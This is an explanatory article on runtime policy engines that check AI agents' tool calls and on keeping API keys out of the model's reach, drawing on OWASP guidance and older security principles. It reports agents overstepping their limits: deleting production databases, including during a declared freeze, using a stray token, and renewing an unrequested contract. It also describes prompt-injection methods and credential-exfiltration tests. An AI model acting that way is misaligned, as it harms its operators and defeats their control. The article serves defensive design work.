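# Deterministic policy engines for AI agents: checking tool calls at execution time and keeping credentials out of the model

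## How an AI agent acts on other systems, and how it can be misled

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program, the application code, runs in a loop. The model only reads and writes text. To send an email, change a database record or pay out money, it must write a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The application code receives the request and runs the function.

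Models sometimes propose harmful tool calls, either because an attacker planted misleading text where the model would read it or because the model made a mistake. A deterministic policy engine guards against both. It is ordinary software that compares each tool call with written rules just before the call runs and returns a verdict: allow, deny, or ask a person. "Deterministic" means that the same call, rules and recorded facts always produce the same verdict, which a language model does not guarantee. Developers can also have application code hold the credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of authority) so that the model never sees them. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, recommends both measures. The way agents are built makes this defence possible, and most of its principles are decades older than language models.

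### One turn of the agent loop

In an invented example, a shop's support agent has three tools. `lookup_order` returns an order's record, `issue_refund` sends money to a card, and `send_email` emails a customer. A customer who paid $64.00 opens a ticket and asks for $18.50 back. In another case, the ticket contains a request in hidden text for the shop to send $4,900 to a new card.

OpenAI and Anthropic document nearly the same loop for such an agent. OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works* both describe a round trip between the model and the application code, which for the shop goes like this:

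1. Application code sends the model the ticket and a list of the tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a description of its purpose, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types.
2. The model returns a tool call, such as the name `lookup_order` with an order number. A field in the response shows that the model has stopped to wait for a result.
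3. Application code reads the name and the arguments and runs the matching function, in this case a database query.
4. Application code adds the result to the conversation as text and sends the whole of it back: the original messages, the model's call and the result.
5. The model proposes another call or writes its final answer. The loop repeats for as long as the model keeps proposing calls.

Anthropic says that the model "never runs anything on its own." Between steps 2 and 3, the tool call is only data. A proposed refund is a few dozen characters in the shop's memory, and no money moves until the shop's code contacts the payment system. Code can therefore always check the call and refuse it before it runs.

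Who controls that point depends on the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, web page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually sees the calls only after they have finished. The developer can decide whether to enable such a tool but cannot inspect each call before it runs. With tools that run shell commands, the developer's code does execute the calls, but one tool name covers almost anything a computer can do, so a check has to interpret the command itself.

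A single response can also contain several calls, so application code has to examine each one. A correctly formatted call may still not be sensible. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema, but if the schema asks for a number, 4,900 fits as well as 18.50. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. This advice is mainly meant to improve reliability, but it is more useful for safety than strict mode. If the program knows which order the customer has selected, code can supply the order number to the refund function instead of having the model write it, so misleading text cannot change the number.

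### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that the model reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It can be direct, where the user types the text, for instance telling a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, or indirect, where someone places it in material the model will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a document. SC Media reports that in 2023 OWASP closely associated prompt injection with users persuading chatbots to ignore their safety policies, and that by 2025 it distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect techniques.

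In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the line can be invisible to human readers as long as the model parses it. A support ticket is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because its author is both the person the agent is helping and a stranger to the shop.

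The weakness arises because a model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and predicts what comes next. The sequence includes the shop's standing instructions, the ticket and the results of earlier tool calls. It also includes the tool definitions, which OpenAI inserts into the system message, the part of the prompt that carries the developer's instructions. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

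David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that it never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can train models to give priority to the proper instructions, mark untrusted passages, or try to detect attacks, and David C expects some of these measures to make prompt injection harder. He is more sceptical of filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in unlimited ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

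That argument concerns what can be guaranteed. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and a well-trained model may rarely fall for them. But a shop that lets a model issue refunds still has to consider what happens when an attack works. David C recommends assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore wants designers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards on what the system can do, and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

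### Harmful calls without an attacker

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. No attacker was involved. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, which held the production data and the latest backups. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

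According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent deleted the data using a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He later confirmed that the company had its data back.

Crane had also given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor had its own safeguards. The rules in the agent's configuration were more text for the model to read, and no code enforced them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

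Fortune (2026) reported a similar case in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, another coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete. It destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data, which Grigorev recovered with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) noted that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes at the time. Digital Today carries a second-hand account of a case closer to the invented shop, in which an IBM vice president, Suja Viswesan, describes a customer service agent that approved refunds against the company's policy.

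These reports come from the people affected and don't show how often agents fail this way. They do show that a defence aimed only at attackers would miss part of the problem. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets unexpected model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. A request to delete a production volume looks the same whether an attacker's text or a model's bad guess produced it, so code that checks tool calls can refuse it without knowing the cause.

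### The reference monitor

Security engineers faced a version of this problem when people began to share computers. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on one machine, and many of those users could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that assumed a malicious user was already inside the system. Keeping outsiders out would not stop such a user, so the panel proposed controlling what programs could do while they ran.

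The central idea of Anderson's report was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson pictured the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing, in the cells. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

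Anderson showed how GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but when a program asked the operating system to do something, most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. That left any checking to the operating system itself, which, with its supporting software, came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test in full.

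A short program that compares a refund with the amount the customer paid could plausibly meet all three of Anderson's requirements. A language model is much less likely to meet them, because nobody can test its response to every possible ticket and the text it is supposed to check can change its behaviour.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, also held that a program running on a user's behalf may do only what that user may do, and explicitly included the operating system's own services in this rule. On the same principle, an agent answering one customer's ticket would have no access to another customer's orders.

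### Least privilege and complete mediation

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Two of them recur throughout the literature on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. In an airline's booking system, a reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings but not to print passenger lists. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principle's main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, if the PocketOS token had only been able to manage domains, the same bad guess would have produced an error message.

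Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, because a path that skips the check in any of these defeats the rule. They added that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the user's authority may have changed since.

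An agent needs both principles. The shop's agent needs permission to issue refunds, so least privilege leaves `issue_refund` in place. On its own, that permission covers a refund of 4,900 dollars as well as one of 18.50, and only a check on the individual call can tell them apart. Checking every call does little good if the agent can also reach the payment system another way, such as with a shell command and a stray token.

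### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

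Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to modify that file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given file, so it used Tymshare's authority to carry out the user's request. A program tricked in this way is called a confused deputy.

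Tymshare first tried to patch the problem by adding a system call for switching between the two authorities, but then found that some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until they required fourteen logical operators. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that people were using legitimately. Anyone who writes rules for agents can expect some of the same trouble. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user would not have had.

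The shop's agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler because it acts on a stranger's text with the shop's authority to pay refunds. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could repair the compiler by keeping its two authorities apart in code. They cannot do that inside a model, where the shop's instructions and the customer's words are part of one sequence, so the separation has to happen in the application code, which has its own record of who opened the ticket. David C likes a rule that came from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule works well for reading a stranger's email, but it is too strict for the shop. A customer may ask for a refund but has no authority to issue one, so an agent with only the customer's privileges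 could never pay the 18.50 dollars. For the agent to keep its refund tool, something outside the model has to decide which refunds go through.

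## What OWASP recommends and why

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free advice on building and defending software. Its best-known documents are top-ten lists of security risks, which are not binding on developers. Its GenAI Security Project maintains one list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and another for agents. The recommendations to keep credentials in application code and to check every tool call go back to the 2025 edition of the LLM list.

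### The 2025 list

OWASP published that edition in November 2024. In the entry on prompt injection, it advises developers to give the application its own API tokens, the credentials that let one program call another, and to handle the functions that use those tokens in code rather than give them to the model. The shop's model could then request a refund, but only the shop's code could contact the payment system.

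OWASP's advice on checking tool calls is in its entry on excessive agency. It traces this vulnerability to tools that can do more than the job needs, accounts with more permissions than it needs, and freedom to take serious actions without approval. Most of the eight remedies limit in advance what an agent can do. A developer can drop unused tools, replace a general shell tool with one that only writes files, or connect to the database through an account that can read but not delete. OWASP also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and that each action run with the permissions of the user it serves.

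The seventh remedy is complete mediation. OWASP wants the systems that receive the agent's requests, not a language model, to decide whether an action is permitted. Developers should have every request checked against security policies. For the shop, the receiving system is the one that pays the refund.

Common software for building agents still left this work to the developer in 2026. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited two agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe, to see whether each one authorises every call again, with its actual argument values, before running it. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none has a default check that applies deterministic rules to the values and refuses the call if the check fails to run. With those defaults, a shop's agent that has access to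 `issue_refund` can issue a refund of any size. Developers can add the check themselves, so the audit covers only the defaults and doesn't show how finished products behave.

### The intent gate

OWASP published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Under tool misuse, the second risk on the list, it describes an "intent gate" that checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. Auth0, which sells login and access-control software, wants these gates for high-impact or irreversible actions, such as moving money, deleting records or changing a system's configuration.

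An example from the list's co-lead shows why the gate has to check intent as well as permission. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a tool that accepts commands in ordinary language, such as a request to clean out old items and summarise the result. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them and then uses its email tool to send the summary, with the affected data, to an outsider. Sotiropoulos describes such sequences as remaining "in policy". The agent has permission for every step, so a gate that checked only permissions would allow them all. Accepting ordinary language makes the problem worse, because a phrase like "old items" gives a rule almost nothing to test.

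The third risk on the list is the abuse of identities and privileges. Sotiropoulos explains that agents often reuse credentials found in their context, their memory or the results of earlier calls. In his example, a programmer's assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores source code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public, which the token allows it to do. Sotiropoulos recommends tokens tied to a single workflow, with continuous authorisation during the work.

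He also recommends approval for each action, though another of his examples shows how approval can fail. A false entry in an agent's memory causes it to tell a finance worker that a supplier payment has met the policy requirements, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. Text that misleads the agent can also mislead a person who sees only the agent's account of the payment, so the approval screen needs to take the amount and recipient directly from the tool call.

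### The 2026 list

OWASP's LLM list of August 2026 puts limiting damage first. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads open by telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone does fool the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach.

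Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), found little added to the entry and concluded that a risk people had already foreseen was now causing real damage.

OWASP added material on agents to its prompt injection entry. One new example closely matches the shop's case. An attacker plants text in a channel that the organisation trusts but almost anyone can write to, such as a support ticket, and the model acts on it "under its own elevated credentials". The model might copy out a database, which the attacker could not have done directly. This is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described, except that the input is a ticket instead of a file name.

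The 2026 list also widens the older warning about leaked system prompts to cover everything the model receives that the user doesn't see, including tool schemas and policy text that the application has looked up. OWASP now calls this risk "hidden context exposure". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the resulting rule that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". Eric (2026), a Taiwanese blogger who read the official document, reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that developers should not put credentials in the hidden context or rely on it alone to limit what the model may do. If the shop's system prompt forbids refunds above the amount paid, the model may well behave better, but the shop still needs code that enforces the limit.

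OWASP limits its LLM list to models that are one component of an application. The agentic list also applies once a model has tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received a donated specification, the Agent Control Standard, for enforcing controls while agents run.

### The argument for a check outside the model

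The reasoning behind the three documents comes down to four premises:

1. A model that reads untrusted text will sometimes obey it, and will sometimes make harmful mistakes without any attacker.
2. Better training and filters make these failures rarer but cannot rule them out.
3. Some tool calls do damage that an operator cannot accept even occasionally.
4. Code that compares a call with fixed rules does not follow instructions in text, so nobody can talk it into an exception.

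Operators should therefore rely on such code, and not on the model, to prevent the damage they cannot accept.

Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, argues against relying on filters in a comment published by ReversingLabs, because every mitigation for prompt injection "lowers probability without reaching zero". A low probability is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of malicious tickets and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 200 tickets has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of getting at least one past it. Real attempts aren't independent, so the filter might recognise what the attacker wants and stop all 200, or the attacker might learn from each refusal and need only a few. A rule that caps refunds at the amount paid refuses the $4,900 call however many tickets the attacker sends.

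In that sense, the shop depends on the gate more than on its filter. The gate still blocks the extra bad calls that reach it if the shop removes the filter, but without the gate, a single ticket that fools the model can move money.

But an attacker who cannot influence how the gate decides may still be able to choose the values it checks. Hidden text could lead the model to propose refunding the full $64.00 the customer paid instead of the $18.50 owed, and a rule that only caps refunds at the amount paid would allow it. The gate can therefore limit harm, but how low the limit is depends on how well the rules are written. Below that limit the model's judgement still matters, so a shop with a gate still benefits from a model that is hard to fool.

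The importance of the third premise depends on the application. The security company Zenity points out that a malicious instruction pasted into a plain chat window usually produces a silly answer at worst. The same model can send private data to a stranger if it has a token and a mailbox. A chatbot without tools has no calls to check, so OWASP's argument gives its developer little reason to build a gate.

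A developer might also ask why the gate can't be a second language model. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) argues that a component cannot limit its own damage, and that a checker from the same model family would share the blind spots of the model it checks. A checker from a different developer would partly answer that objection. But it would still be a language model, and if it read the ticket to judge the refund, the attacker's text would reach it too. Mend.io sells software that verifies AI-written code, so it has a commercial reason to favor outside checkers.

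### What the incident data can and cannot show

In earlier editions, OWASP ranked the risks by consensus among practitioners. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The leads chose this split so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn the judgement of people who do the work, Help Net Security reports.

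The vote and the incident data both supported moving excessive agency up. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clean examples reach a public database, so the count understates the danger.

That is plausible, but the counts would also be low if prompt injection seldom did much harm. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many attacks people attempted, how many the defences stopped and how many systems were exposed, and a collection of incidents includes none of those figures. The data therefore don't support Invicti's conclusion that the low count "means the defenses are working".

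Two other explanations could account for part of the gap. Many losses probably never become public, since a shop that pays out a fraudulent refund has little reason to report it to a vulnerability database. A single incident can also involve several of the ten risks. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 list that sorts them into ways in, amplifiers and final impacts, with excessive agency among the amplifiers. If an attacker gets in through prompt injection and does the damage through excessive permissions, the incident could be counted under either risk. Routinely counting such incidents under excessive agency would lower the figure for prompt injection even if no defence had worked.

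The published totals also don't separate systems that had a gate from systems that didn't, so they can't show that OWASP's remedy reduces harm, though they can help show where harm occurs.

Misinformation, OWASP's term for believable but wrong output, had the opposite pattern. Voters placed it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, so it rose from ninth to seventh. OWASP includes cases in which wrong output triggers a tool call, so the result supports a defence that works whether or not there is an attacker. Mend.io goes further and says that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. OWASP's incident data can't confirm that, because they measure how often failures happen rather than how much they cost.

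A gate would stop only some of these mistakes. Invicti imagines a programming assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket about it, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. Filing tickets is part of the assistant's job, so a rule that checks arguments would not block this ticket if it had a valid format and a permitted destination.

### The vendors behind the lists

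Some of the people who write OWASP's lists work for companies that sell the controls. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. In OWASP's September announcement, he called for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition with Wilson, is a director at Zenity, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. Zenity sells software that blocks agents' tool calls, and its co-founder Michael Bargury sits on the expert review board for OWASP's work on agents. The GenAI Security Project's new sponsors include WitnessAI, whose chief executive said in the September announcement that security teams need guidance on runtime controls.

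Zenity discloses the double role. Its article on the 2026 list says that OWASP endorses no vendor. The article also marks the risks that Zenity's product covers only partly or not at all. It tells customers that the product's policies only detect problems by default, so someone has to turn on blocking for each policy.

These interests could affect the ranking more easily than they could affect the reasoning. Votes make up three-quarters of the ranking, and outsiders cannot see why each person voted that way. Anyone can check the argument for a gate step by step, and its main idea is older than the vendors. Anderson's panel reached that idea in 1972, when it chose to control what programs could do while they ran. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency with no such product to sell, also recommends deterministic limits on what an agent can do.

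### OpenAI's advice to companies

OpenAI, which develops models itself, gives similar advice. Its guide for heads of security, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and enforcing the limits with controls that still work when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. This advice is not fully independent of OWASP's, because OpenAI cites both OWASP's agentic list and its entry on excessive agency. OpenAI also has an interest in how people divide the blame, and it holds the person or organisation that deploys an agent responsible for the outcome.

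The guide's most useful example is an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the payment rules, but nobody has asked the agent to enter into a contract. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent, however, may infer that the renewal helps with its task. OpenAI wants a limit tied to the task and a separate approval, because a cap on amounts would miss this payment.

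OpenAI distinguishes controls that enforce a limit from checks that only advise. A policy can block a payment above a threshold, while a model that reviews the action can flag something ambiguous and suggest that a person look at it. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. It does allow "guardian agents", which evaluate other agents' requests and can authorise access. Under its rule, a company that uses one as an adviser would still need a fixed limit on the most damaging actions.

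To decide where limits belong, OpenAI suggests finding the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Without a gate, the shop's agent could make a payment as large as the shop's payment account allows. With a rule that caps total refunds at the amount paid, the most it could refund on this customer's order is $64.00. The rule has to count earlier refunds, or the agent could refund the same $64.00 repeatedly.

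OpenAI says that "no single control layer can determine that an action is safe" and recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In another of its examples, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Rules on the repository should block both changes, and the agent should be allowed to propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but these controls stop the harm before it reaches the live system.

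If strict limits get in the way of legitimate work, people may turn to unsupervised tools. OpenAI acknowledges this risk more openly than OWASP does in its short list of remedies. OpenAI therefore wants operators to know which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. When an action needs approval, the reviewer should see its proposed effect, the resource it affects and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

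OpenAI advises companies to avoid giving agents long-lived or shared passwords or API keys. A trusted service can store the sensitive credentials and issue short-lived tokens, each for a particular task and resource, while keeping their use outside the agent's context window (the text the model receives). The system that receives a token should still check separately whether the action is allowed, because a valid credential proves only that its holder may connect. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company accepted a valid token for a deletion that nobody had requested.

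## Why the application holds the credentials and the model does not

The shop's payment provider moves money for anyone who sends a request containing the shop's secret key, a long random string. The shop could keep this key in the model's context, in the environment where the agent's code runs, or in a separate process that the agent cannot read. The environment here means files and environment variables, which are named settings a program receives when it starts.

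| Where the key is | How it can leak | What an attacker can then do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | The model's replies, tool arguments, generated code, logs, saved conversations, the agent's long-term memory | Use the key from any computer until someone revokes it |
| Files and environment variables | Commands and scripts that read them, debugging output, command-line arguments, temporary files; once the model has seen the key, also every route out of the context | Use the key from any computer until someone revokes it |
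| A separate process | That process's own logs and error messages, or a break-in | With a leak, use the key from any computer; without one, only ask for actions that the application offers |

### Theft and misuse

If hidden text in a ticket causes the agent to email the key to an attacker, the attacker can send refund requests straight to the provider for any order the shop has taken. The attacker can also do whatever else the key permits, such as reading customers' payment records. These requests bypass the shop's cap on refunds, which is in the shop's own code. They keep working until someone at the shop notices and revokes the key.

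If only the code behind `issue_refund` can use the key, an attacker can do less with the same hidden text. The model can propose a refund, but the shop's code decides whether to contact the provider. If that code doesn't check the arguments, the agent might still pay out $4,900. But the attacker has to go through the agent for every payment, the shop's code can record each one, and switching off the agent ends the attack.

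Some credentials expire within minutes or permit only a few kinds of request. These limits reduce the damage a thief can do, but the thief's requests still bypass the shop's checks for as long as the credential works.

### A key in the model's context

A developer might paste the API key into the system prompt so that the model can write it into each payment request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace how such a key spreads. Before the agent sends its first request, there may be copies in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. The application also resends the key on every turn with the rest of the conversation. Someone who later gets into the shop's logs can take the key without fooling the model.

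A model can only use a key in its context by writing it out, in a tool call or in a piece of code. An instruction never to reveal the key therefore has to mean "write it here and nowhere else", and the model applies that distinction after reading the attacker's ticket, which can influence where it writes the key.

Models often keep a secret when asked for it directly. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, including requests to ignore all previous instructions, but the researchers could still detect traces of the numbers in other output. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a story. No story contained the word, but a model given "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great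 lens. When a model then had to match a word to one of two stories, it chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Neither experiment shows that a model would give away a payment key by accident, because a key has no theme and is useless unless every character is right. An attacker who keeps trying is a bigger worry. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, but 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker only needs to obtain a key once, because they keep the copy.

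### A key in the agent's environment

Developers commonly put keys in environment variables, or in a text file called `.env` that sets them. This is an improvement for the shop's agent because none of its three tools can read a file or list the variables.

A shell tool removes most of that protection. One short command prints every environment variable, and the application adds the output to the conversation like any other tool result. The key is then in the model's context and can leak in all the same ways. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes the `.env` file as a convenience for developers rather than a security boundary, and treats a written instruction not to read secrets as a preference. Claude Code has rules that stop its built-in file tools and shell commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `head`, from reading chosen files, but an agent that can write and run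 its own script has other ways to open them.

Agents sometimes print keys without being asked. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents on small repositories and mistakenly left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. In one run, the agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key, so the mistake did no harm in the experiment.

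An attacker can get a key without the model displaying it, because a single command can read the key and send it out. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. The instruction came from the user, so the defences inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as keeping the file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

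Many credentials leak without an attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give agents new abilities. They searched the files for credentials and ran suspicious skills with fake keys to see where the keys went. They found 520 skills (3.1%) that leaked credentials, 437 of them through carelessness rather than malice. Debugging messages and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in those 437 skills. In ordinary software, a developer who prints a token while testing may be the only person to see it. Agent software feeds printed output to the model, so the token enters the conversation, where someone can ask for it. One skill for Google's office tools printed both the token that gave access to an account and the token for renewing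 that access.

The same study found keys in source code, command-line arguments and temporary files. After the problems were reported, developers removed keys from 107 repositories, but the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Deleting a key from a file does not cancel it, so the owner also has to revoke it at the service that accepts it.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of an Anthropic product that ran the code Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. An attacker's text "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and the attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens, but that meant guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token, and the guess would become less safe as models improved. Anthropic instead redesigned the product so that the code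 could not reach the tokens.

### A key in a separate process

A separate process holds the key and adds it to the outgoing request when the agent asks for an action. In NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, a design for companies that deploy agents, "raw secrets never enter the agent process". But if the separate process runs under the same user account as the agent's shell and reads the key from an ordinary file, the agent can probably read that file too. Running the process on a different machine, or under an account whose files the agent cannot open, protects the key better.

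Kenney and colleagues tested this arrangement in a product made by their employer, Corvic. From inside the environment where the agent's code runs, they searched the environment variables, 12 usual locations for credential files and the headers of their own outgoing requests. They found no key, although a request to GitHub that needed one succeeded. They also called three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no key appeared there. All 16 checks came out as expected. The results are encouraging, but the test was small, was run by the vendor and didn't cover redirects, where a service sends a request on to another address.

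One connection in the test did not work because the product put the key in the request's header, while the provider expected it in the URL. Nothing leaked, but a shop with the same fault would be unable to pay refunds until someone fixed it.

The separate process can still leak the key by writing the full request to a log or passing on an error message that contains the key. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend removing credentials from logs even when the agent never handles them.

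### What isolation would have changed in three incidents

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a theft that isolation addresses directly. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a rented server that also held an API key for buying access to public AI models. The researcher had used AI to write a web dashboard for the agents, and a bug silently disabled the dashboard's login check. An attacker found the dashboard, asked an agent for the key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits that the model developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments also use a lot of credits, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

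If a service on another machine had held the key, the agent could not have handed it over. The attacker could still have misused the agents. The attacker had also installed a separate login for the server, and might have used the server to buy model access through the service that held the key. But shutting down the server would have ended that access, and the service could have enforced its own spending limit.

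Hiding credentials from the model would not have helped in the Replit case of July 2025, in which a coding agent wiped Jason Lemkin's live database. SaaStr, Lemkin's community for software companies, published an account of the incident. Replit used one database for both development and live customer data, and its agent could write to it as part of its normal work. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Nobody stole a credential, and the agent didn't need to find one, so its commands would have run even if Replit had hidden the database password perfectly.

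The agent needed narrower permissions, which Lemkin's instructions didn't provide, even though they included eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible", according to Fortune. Replit then gave each application separate development and live databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. That change would have protected the live records whatever the agent tried to do. SaaStr was less impressed by a new mode in which users can only plan and chat with the agent, because it doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze on changes.

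The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 falls between these two cases. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to delete the volume and then looked for a token that would let it. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The long-lived token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system treated the agent's request like one from any deployment script.

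If the agent had been unable to read the token, it could not have sent that request itself. But a separate process that attached the token to every request to Railway would still have let the deletion through, while one that allowed only changes to web domains, the purpose for which Crane had created the token, would have blocked it.

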